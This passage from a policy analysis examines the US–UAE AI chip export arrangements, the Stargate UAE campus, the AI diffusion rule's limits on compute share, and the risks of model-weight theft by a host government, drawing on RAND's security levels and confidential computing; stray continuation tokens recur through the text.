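These chips were for Microsoft's own cloud, which the American company was expanding anyway. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, puts Microsoft's planned spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, with more than half of it coming after the start of 2026.

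In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The statement is undated, but Pietsch (2025) reported it on 19 November in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the parties were still working out at least some of the details six months after the framework.

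At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first stage. The true figure is probably a little higher, perhaps 80 or 90 megawatts, because a GB300-class chip uses more power than the B200 in Heim's estimate. It is also unclear whether the department was counting chips or modules. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module containing two AI chips and an ordinary processor, so 35,000 modules would contain 70,000 AI chips and need about twice the power. But the department called them "Blackwell chips", which more naturally means single chips.

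On that reading, G42 had received about a third of the yearly share in the leaked draft. It would need roughly 65,000 more chips, under its own name or a partner's, to fill the first 200 megawatts. BIS could therefore still control the pace of the project through individual license decisions until the summer of 2026.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS gave up much of that power in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a final rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 without a public comment period. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's growing defense ties with the United States and its recent "key role" in the American war against Iran.

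Under the rule, BIS removed the UAE from country group D:4, the missile-technology group that had made AI chip exports to the UAE subject to a license, and from D:3, the equivalent for chemical and biological weapons. It added the UAE to A:5, which consists mostly of American allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan. This formally places the UAE among the close partners for which Aschenbrenner made an exception, though his exception was for democracies.

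By itself, the move would have let sellers ship AI chips to almost every buyer in the UAE without a license, because the license requirement covers only countries in certain D groups that are not also in A:5, and companies with headquarters or parents in places such as China. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE specifically, so a seller still needs a license to ship advanced AI chips there unless the final recipient and all the end users are on a new list of approved organizations.

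G42 and Core42 are on the list, and they can receive both categories of controlled AI chips without a license until 6 April 2027. Eight American companies are also on it: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The American companies' approval covers their subsidiaries and has no end date. They also get broader access to other controlled goods, including thermal cameras that BIS expects them to use for data center security. Anthropic, one of the main developers of frontier models, is not among them.

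Under the rule, Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can also receive the best chips without a license, with no end date. BIS excluded state-owned companies and government contractors, so a firm doesn't qualify just because an agency controls it. But a ministry could buy a cluster and run it with its own staff. That would differ considerably from the campus announced in May 2025, which was for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies.

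BIS treated MGX differently, writing that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the fund for chips and servers going to the UAE. MGX still has to go through the licensing process, and BIS can refuse because it has only stated an intent.

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally reviews export license applications, has no stated role. Its absence could matter, since Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate fully from China.

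Under the rule, an approved buyer can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. If the governments did agree on 500,000 chips a year, BIS did not write that number into the regulation. BIS also did not make license-free delivery conditional on matching investment in the United States or on an American company operating the data center. Lutnick's promise about operators may still be in the unpublished agreement or in private contracts, but the rule lets a seller ship chips to G42 without showing that an American company will run them.

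Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) make a related criticism in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, arguing that BIS imposed its security conditions through licenses, so they don't apply to chips that G42 buys without one. This seems legally correct, and it means those chips lack the arrangement's most enforceable protection. G42 still has a practical reason to follow the old conditions while it waits for a decision about its status after April. BIS also kept its general bans on dangerous end uses and users, and it has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

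*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) disputes press accounts that describe military goods, satellites and computing hardware as license-free for the UAE. For most of these goods, BIS widened access to license exceptions, which are standing permissions with conditions and record-keeping requirements. The objection is weaker for AI chips going to approved buyers, because BIS itself calls those shipments "license-free".

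### The "US company" clause

G42 and Core42 got their status for only 270 days. BIS said that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep it. American export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and didn't know how seriously to take it.

BIS put this condition in the explanatory part of the rule. The regulation itself has only a note that the authorization "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under a strict reading, G42 and Core42 would lose their authorization unless BIS acted, even if they had become American by then. BIS would presumably act, but the companies can't keep the authorization on their own by filing the right papers.

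Nobody has said officially what becoming a US company would involve. G42 could register a company in an American state, which would be cheap and change little about who makes decisions in Abu Dhabi. It could sell a majority of its shares to Americans. EnterpriseAM also suggests a middle course, in which G42 would put its most sensitive business under American control with a separate board.

Some evidence suggests that the administration wants a real sale. Leber and colleagues cite reports that Emirati officials promised G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors". According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would follow the rules. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that she expected Abu Dhabi to keep its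 chip status without restructuring the company.

Selling G42 to American owners would hurt its business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal and political control. Leber told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Sheikh Tahnoun would also have to give up control of a company central to his country's plans.

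A sale of G42 to American owners would matter most in ordinary times. The new owners could choose its managers, and American prosecutors could reach the company more easily. But the buildings would stay in Abu Dhabi, so the sale would do little to prevent a seizure.

The deadline gives Washington some leverage, since BIS can let the authorization lapse without having to justify a new restriction. BIS can also amend or withdraw the rest of the rule. Park contrasts the UAE's standing status with Saudi Arabia's license, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. The UAE's position is better, but Leber and colleagues think a new administration might reverse it. Revocation would stop new deliveries and spare parts but leave the installed chips in place.

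### Construction and OpenAI's missing lease

Work on Stargate UAE started in 2025. In June 2026 Khaleej Times expected the first phase to be complete in the third quarter. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company who said that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran. But on 27 October Zanon wrote that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond it was still only planned.

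These accounts are compatible if the buildings are nearly ready and the chips are not yet running, but this is a guess. The confident statements come from people with an interest in the project. The full 200 megawatts would be only 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. The Emirati authorities are reconsidering the layout of the rest of the campus because of Iranian attacks. G42 told Reuters in September that work was going as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review".

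The tenant's identity is also in doubt. In mid-September the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the project and that its part in the deal appeared to be on hold, according to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

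A few days earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that it was working with the UAE and making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". This account was more optimistic than the report about the lease but doesn't contradict it. G42 can make progress on the buildings while OpenAI waits to see whether the war resumes, and OpenAI's statement doesn't commit it to paying rent.

OpenAI is still expanding its business in Abu Dhabi. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported on 3 November that the company had signed agreements there with the government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These agreements would bring OpenAI customers and possibly capital, but selling AI services to an Emirati ministry doesn't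 require OpenAI to rent a data center in the UAE.

If OpenAI doesn't become a tenant, G42 could look for another American company or give the space to Core42. With the July rule in force, G42 could fill the first stage with its own chips if Nvidia delivers them before April. The choice of tenant also affects security. An American company with its own frontier model would bring the most valuable weights to the site and have the strongest reason to protect them. Core42 might have nothing there worth stealing, but an Emirati company would be running the cluster.

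The terms divide among the four kinds of control as follows. A term marked "reported" has no official text behind it.

| Kind of control | Term | Basis | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory and law | Five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | U.S. Department of Commerce | The UAE |
| Territory and law | Closer alignment of Emirati security regulations with American ones | White House | The UAE, which promises to use its powers in a certain way |
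| Ownership | G42 builds the campus | U.S. Department of Commerce | The UAE, through G42, for the buildings; chips may belong to tenants |
| Ownership | Emirati backing for equally large US data centers | White House | Emirati investors gain a share in American sites |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status | Federal Register | The UAE for now; American investors after a majority sale |
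| Operation | American companies operate the data centers | U.S. Department of Commerce | American companies, perhaps jointly with G42 |
| Operation | Audits and oversight by both governments | Al Otaiba | Shared |
| Operation | OpenAI's tenancy at Stargate UAE | Reported unsigned: ПРАЙМ | Undecided |
| Supply | 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Reported draft: Malay Mail, Hawkins and colleagues | The United States, if the quota ever applied |
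| Supply | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, with conditions | U.S. Department of Commerce | The United States |
| Supply | License-free chips for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | Federal Register | The United States, mainly through the expiry date |
| Supply | License-free chips for Emirati agencies and eight US companies | Federal Register | The United States, but only by changing the rule |
| Supply | Favorable review of licenses involving MGX | Federal Register | The United States, case by case |

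## Whether the most capable AI would be trained or run in the UAE

The two governments published terms on who would build the Abu Dhabi campus and who could buy chips for it, but none on which AI models could run there. Aschenbrenner's first premise was that clusters of this size may be the ones that train and run AGI. Supporters of the agreements describe a more ordinary use. The Emirati announcement, reproduced in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), presents the campus as a regional platform from which American cloud companies can offer "latency-friendly services to nearly half of the global population". Latency, the delay before a user gets a reply, grows with distance.

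### The case for keeping training at home

If American companies trained their models in the United States and used data centers in Abu Dhabi only to serve users, the agreements would look much safer. The UAE would host finished models, most of which the public could already use through an app, but not the training data, the code or the unreleased versions. A government that seized the site would gain computing power but not the means to make the next model. The companies also have a commercial reason to train in the United States, because they want to do their largest training runs on their largest clusters, which so far are there.

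Latency, however, is a weak reason to put so much capacity in the Gulf. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia takes a little over a tenth of a second, or perhaps two tenths along real cable routes. That delay is annoying in a spoken conversation but hardly matters when a model takes half a minute to answer or spends an hour on a programming task. For such work, chips in Abu Dhabi could serve a customer in Ohio almost as well as one in Mumbai, and they could also serve an AI company's own researchers.

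Patel and colleagues, who support the project, call the campus the region's key hub for training as well as inference and welcome it as "a deeper cushion for America's compute shortfall". If they are right, American AI companies would send work to Abu Dhabi because they had run out of computing capacity at home, and that work would not have to serve users in the region.

### How inference contributes to building AI

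Even a small inference site has to hold a copy of the model's weights. Meta, for example, released a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B that runs on a single server with eight H100s. Limiting the size of a Gulf data center therefore does little to prevent theft of the weights. It does more to reduce the harm if the host country seizes the chips or uses them as leverage, because that harm depends on how much computing power the country could take or withhold.

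The division between training and inference has also become less clear since 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can use more computing power. The same weights are therefore more capable on a large inference cluster than on a small one. Companies can also train later models on the best of these worked answers.

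Reinforcement learning uses inference during training, as Aschenbrenner noted in his interview. Copies of the model generate attempts at a task, which often takes most of the computing and can be done on another continent. Only adjusting the weights requires tightly linked chips. The machines that adjust the weights then send the new ones to the copies for another round. Sending the 0.8 terabytes of Meta's model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a minute.

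In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model it had trained in roughly this way, with contributors around the world generating the attempts on their own machines. The model has only 32 billion weights, so it does not prove that the method works for a frontier model. Still, an AI company could plausibly describe a UAE site as an inference site while doing much of its next model's training there.

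In Aschenbrenner's forecast, automated AI research is the step that leads to superintelligence. This research would run largely as inference. To improve a company's methods, the automated researchers would need access to its code and past experimental results as well as their own weights. A site that hosted them would therefore hold many of the secrets that are supposed to stay in America.

A company could still keep all of this work at home and send only its public models to Abu Dhabi. The distinction would then be useful, but it would separate public products from internal development. Outsiders would find that harder to check than whether a site has the right hardware for training.

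### What the published terms allow

None of the published terms requires companies to keep their internal development in the United States. In May 2025 the two governments reserved the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers, which restricts who can be a customer but not what customers do there. Lutnick said that American companies would offer cloud services throughout the region, but he did not rule out other uses. The July 2026 BIS rule, as published in the Federal Register, does not cap the share of a company's computing that could go to the UAE, prohibit training frontier models there or set conditions on storing their weights.

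BIS kept its general restrictions on dangerous uses, including one on training. According to the law firm Covington's analysis, *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a supplier may need a license if it knows that the chips will train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This restriction would not apply to an American company training its own best model in Abu Dhabi.

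BIS may have written stricter limits into the unpublished conditions of the 2025 licenses, and the companies may have agreed to such limits in private contracts. But the license conditions wouldn't cover chips that arrive without a license. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies choose what to train or run in the UAE.

AI companies would have good reason to use whichever site was ready first. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to avoid the delay. Carnegie ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive places to build. A company with a model to train and no spare power at home would find it expensive to use a finished site in Abu Dhabi only for serving chatbot users.

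### The campus and the largest American sites

Whether a company could train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi depends partly on how the site compares in size with the largest data centers of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, measures their size by IT power, the power available to the computing hardware alone. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first among operating sites, at 1,037 megawatts. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 megawatts, the same as in September. But Epoch AI's main database page gives 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, which would make it the largest. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order at the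 top is uncertain.

The table gives ranges because the UAE announcements don't specify whether their figures include cooling. If they do, the figures would need to be divided by 1.4, Epoch's usual allowance for operators other than the biggest cloud companies.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 140–200 | Under construction |
| Stargate UAE, whole cluster | 710–1,000 | Mostly planned |
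| UAE–US AI Campus | 3,600–5,000 | Planned, no completion date |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 824 | Operating |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | Operating |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | Operating |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 | Planned for 2028 |

The first stage would have between a ninth and a sixth of the power of Colossus 2. All of Stargate UAE would be about as large as OpenAI's Abilene site is now. The full campus would be at least 1.5 times the size of the biggest American site that Epoch expects to be finished by 2028. But several tenants would probably share the campus, and five one-gigawatt clusters belonging to different companies are less useful for a single training run than one five-gigawatt cluster.

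Even the first stage is big enough to train a strong model. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Abilene's 824 megawatts supported about 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. At that rate, the first stage in Abu Dhabi would have 180,000 to 250,000. Meta used 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would take such a cluster five to seven days if it ran as efficiently as Meta's.

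*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. If that rate has held since Llama's release in July 2024, a comparable frontier model in late 2026 would need about 25 times as much computing as Llama did. Training it would take four to six months on the first stage of Stargate UAE and about a month on the full gigawatt. These rough figures suggest that the first stage would be a slow and unattractive place to train a frontier model in 2026, while the complete site would be a good one.

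The Abu Dhabi campus would soon fall behind without new chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in 2030 will need nine gigawatts, nearly twice the power planned for the entire campus. If Abu Dhabi takes until 2030 to finish the campus, it may never have the world's largest cluster.

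### The UAE's share of world computing power

Aschenbrenner's example of a dangerous share was a quarter of all computing capacity, spread over several Gulf states. The UAE is far below that today. In an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries, including the UAE.

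Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the UAE alone, but the known licenses give a rough estimate. Microsoft's two sets of licensed chips come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, and G42's 35,000 newer chips to about 90,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If all the licensed chips had been delivered, they would have made up about 0.7 percent of that total. This estimate leaves out chips that arrived before the 2023 license requirement, other cloud companies' chips, and anything shipped under the July rule. The world total has also grown, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

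Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, gives a much larger figure, ranking the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That exceeds Stanford's count for the whole world and would require each chip to match about 120 H100s. Voronoi probably included planned sites, but even the full campus, filled with the chips now used at Abilene, would have only about four to six million H100-equivalents.

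Those four to six million would be between a quarter and a third of Stanford's world total, which resembles Aschenbrenner's example. But the campus won't be finished for years, and Stanford reports that world capacity has been growing 3.3 times a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a European audience, projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts by 2031, somewhat less than 11 percent of the world total. This implies a world total of at least 190 gigawatts, of which the five in Abu Dhabi would be less than 3 percent. The share would be larger if construction slowed elsewhere, or if it included other Gulf states building on the same scale.

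A host country's leverage depends more on its share of each company's computing than on its share of the world's. OpenAI's Abilene site is the third largest that Epoch tracks, and a full Stargate UAE would roughly match it. If OpenAI rented all of that capacity, the Emirati government could interrupt a good part of the company's work while hosting only a percent or two of the world's chips.

### The AI diffusion rule

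The Biden administration had already included limits on the share of a company's AI computing power that could be located abroad in a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the "AI diffusion rule"), on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan as saying that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Aschenbrenner had reached the same conclusion about training in his essay seven months earlier.

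BIS divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy practically none. The UAE was in the large middle group, where each country had an allocation. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country had used up its allocation, then refuse them. The groups did not closely follow forms of government. Combs notes that the democracies Poland, Greece and Switzerland were in the same group as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

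Companies from the United States and the allied countries could apply for a status called Universal Validated End User instead of seeking a separate license for each data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published conditions for this status limited where a company could place its AI computing power. No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

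An American company with this status and one million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, including the UAE, so it would need at least four such countries to use the full allowance. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 70,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, which is less than the capacity of the first stage of Stargate UAE.

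BIS measured the limits by processing power rather than number of chips. If the company's million chips were old and it wanted to send the UAE new ones three times as powerful, it could send only about 23,000.

With each limited to 7 percent, American companies would need a combined 71 gigawatts of data centers before they could fill all five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. The 99 sites in Epoch's database total 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. The campus was therefore far too large for the rule when Trump announced it, though it might have fitted by about 2030 if the industry kept growing. An advantage of limiting shares instead of sizes is that the limit grows with the industry. A fixed ceiling of, say, 500 megawatts would have allowed sites as large as any in the world in early 2025, but sites of that size would be ordinary a few years later.

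BIS also treated training and inference differently. A company with the status could not train one of the most advanced models outside the allied group, "in whole or in part", without permission. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, with an exemption for models no more powerful than the best openly available ones. But BIS permitted fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, if it used no more than 25 percent as many operations as the original training. If a company had used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in Texas, it could use another 10²⁶ to fine-tune it in Abu Dhabi. That would allow a good deal of reinforcement learning, if BIS counted it as fine-tuning.

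The Biden administration allowed inference in the UAE. American companies could store even their newest model weights there if a company from the United States or an allied country owned or operated the facility and met detailed security requirements. The administration accepted a risk Aschenbrenner had warned against, relying on American operation to protect the weights and on the percentage limits to keep any one host from having too much computing power.

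The share limits had a significant gap because BIS counted the chips a company owned. Most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI could have rented capacity in the UAE from several owners, each within its own limit, and done much more than 7 percent of its computing there. A better rule would have counted the computing each developer used, though that would have been harder for BIS to audit than a list of chips.

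BIS did not explain in its announcement why it chose 7 percent. The figure looks cautious compared with Aschenbrenner's seizure example. If a host seized 7 percent of American companies' computing power, the companies would keep about thirteen times as much as it had taken, rather than three times as much, as in his example. That difference would matter a great deal in a race between the companies and the host. It would matter less for his fear of new biological weapons, since he never explains why 33 million automated researchers could design them but seven million could not.

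Companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025, the day Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the campus. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. News reports have generally treated the rule as gone since then, but Covington notes that as of July 2026 BIS had neither formally rescinded it nor issued the promised replacement. BIS still relies on part of its text to require licenses for Emirati buyers not on its approved list. But it does not enforce the limits of 7, 25 and 50 percent, so an American company on that list can put as much of its computing power in the UAE as it likes.

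## Theft of model weights by those with physical access

Aschenbrenner's first fear was that the host country would steal the weights. Hackers in any country can try to steal weights wherever they are stored, so a Gulf site increases the risk only if control of the territory makes theft easier. Because BIS doesn't enforce the AI diffusion rule, the safety of any weights in Abu Dhabi depends on the companies' own precautions and on license conditions that aren't public.

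### What a host government can do that a hacker can't

A remote hacker has to find a software flaw or trick an employee, then copy a very large file over a network that the company may be monitoring. A host government has more options, including more ways to pressure staff. Any spy can offer a technician a bribe, but the host can also threaten to jail him or cancel his residence permit, and its laws may require him to help and keep quiet. Nearly nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners, so most of the workforce would be vulnerable to threats of deportation.

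The host government can also get its own people into the building as electricians, fire inspectors or cleaners, and it can issue them real credentials. Criminals have gained this kind of access with fake ones. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how criminals posing as overnight janitors bugged computers at a Japanese bank's London office, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

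Before installation, servers also pass through customs and warehouses, where the host could alter them. The CIA and West German intelligence went further and secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to RAND, this let them read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

Finally, the host can monitor the power and network lines. This is the side-channel risk in Aschenbrenner's footnote, and RAND's report suggests that he overstated it. Many experts think a thief could not extract a whole set of weights this way, because the signals carry too little information and the weights are too large. But a thief might still extract an encryption key and use it to unlock an encrypted copy of the weights taken by other means. A typical key is 32 bytes long, about 25 billion times smaller than the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

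RAND concludes that encryption alone cannot protect data from an attacker with physical access. It also warns that model weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. The UAE's services have at least shown that they are willing to use hacking. In 2021, three former employees of US intelligence agencies or the military agreed to pay $1.68 million to resolve US criminal charges over their work for an Emirati company that hacked for the UAE government.

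### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures at the site |
|---|---|---|
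| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud company's ordinary data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Logs of all access, no personal devices near the machines, hardware limits on outgoing data |
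| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of equipment |

At SL5, RAND also recommends protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, with hardware bought only from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024 it judged this level "currently not possible". The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

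They also argued over limits on outgoing data, because these limits work much better for a small research site than for a campus meant to serve half the world. A model sends each user perhaps 400 bytes a second, so a site with 10,000 simultaneous users needs to send about 4 megabytes a second. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic, removing Llama's 0.8 terabytes of weights would take about 230 days. At a site with a million simultaneous users, it would take a little over two days. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

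RAND's security levels don't transfer directly to a foreign site, because its analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly from outside. A data center that reached SL4 against Chinese intelligence could fall well short of it against the host government, which controls the local police, customs and power company.

### How far the AI companies have got

AI companies do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were further behind. She was well placed to judge, as a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies on defenses against hostile states, but the estimate was her own impression from dealing with the companies.

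The companies have probably improved their security since then, but there is little evidence of it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) covers the protection of research methods rather than weights, and says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures it recommends at the lower levels.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of what this would take. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want SL5 mainly to protect a company that is close to automating its own AI research, the stage that also worries Aschenbrenner most.

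The draft borrows the construction rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Machines with access to the weights would sit inside a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding and filtered power to keep outsiders from learning anything from the machines' emissions. People would enter through double doors that stop one person from following another in. At least two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times and would escort every repair worker.

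Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add much of this quickly once a threat becomes urgent, so builders need to include it from the start. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are reportedly almost finished, and neither government has disclosed whether they include such rooms. If the redesign reported by The Straits Times divides the campus into several sites, each site that holds weights will need its own shielding, guards and vetted staff.

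RAND is more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) than in its 2024 study. It describes an SL5 site for running finished models and argues that companies could build one now with proven technology. But the site would have limited outside connections, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on entry, so it would be a poor fit for a commercial cloud campus like Abu Dhabi's. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency services and pilot projects.

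### Encryption in use and attestation

A technical solution would be to protect the weights even from the building's owner. Companies already encrypt weights in storage and while sending them over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine can try to copy them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor keep the weights encrypted everywhere except in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read.

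The company also needs to verify that the chip is genuine and running approved software, which it does through attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it. When the machine starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with that key. A computer at the company's headquarters sends the key that unlocks the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved version.

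If confidential computing worked against every attack, an American company could run its best model in a building it didn't trust. The host could seize the machines or switch them off but would get only encrypted data. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although RAND thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

The technology has improved, but it still isn't designed to stop an attacker who controls the site. In 2025 academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections on Intel and AMD processors. Both manufacturers replied that they do not design the protections to withstand physical attacks of that kind. This position is reasonable for most customers, who worry about hackers and dishonest administrators and trust their cloud company to guard the building, but it is much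 less reassuring when the potential thief controls the territory.

G42 has permission to buy Nvidia's GB300s, which contain Nvidia's own main processor, so the 2025 findings do not automatically apply to them. But Thiergart and colleagues write that "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks", and they identify another weakness in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Its AI chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection. They expect better hardware to take years to develop, so the chips going into Abu Dhabi now will probably never meet their standard.

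### Which safeguards are public at the UAE sites

G42 gives the fullest public description of security at its sites. Its "Regulated Technology Environment" includes physical access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated computing from other work. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. After receiving its chip license in November 2025, G42 announced that the system would apply to the new chips and had approval under Commerce Department guidelines.

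G42 also says its controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security measures. This reveals little about how strong the controls are, because the catalog covers everything from routine office systems to highly sensitive ones, and organizations choose measures from it to suit their needs. Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft on the same catalog, so a site could follow its principles at almost any of RAND's security levels.

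G42 has announced further plans to verify the location of its chips and to track their use with cryptography. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, says in Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* that the approach could give American policymakers "unprecedented" confidence. But this approach and the "strong security guarantees" that Lutnick described in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of the campus are both mainly meant to stop chips or rented computing power from reaching China. A thief can copy weights without moving or renting a chip, and neither G42's description nor the department's announcement mentions weights.

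The two governments and G42 have not said who screens the staff, which outside body audits the sites, who holds the encryption keys, or whether American or Emirati guards would respond to an alarm. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of how the guards work could help a thief. But naming an auditor and a security standard reveals very little, and American cloud companies routinely name both when they sell to the US government.

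Patel and colleagues, who consider the risks manageable, propose four layers of protection for weights in the UAE. Operators would defend the network as well as the best American clouds do, keep weights in protected hardware with limits on outgoing data, monitor the buildings and allow surprise inspections, and screen employees. These are sensible measures against outsiders. However, the proposed employee screening relies on continual contact with both American and Emirati intelligence agencies. That would help to catch a Chinese agent on the staff, but Emirati intelligence would be unlikely to expose its own agent.

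### How much risk a foreign site adds

Supporters of the agreements can point out that American sites are far from safe. If Thiergart's estimate was right, a leading intelligence agency could probably have stolen most companies' weights in 2025 without going near a data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that software flaws cause a large share of data breaches and that leading AI companies can have to secure up to billions of lines of code. RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches involved some physical element, though few of those involved states trying to steal anything as valuable as a frontier model.

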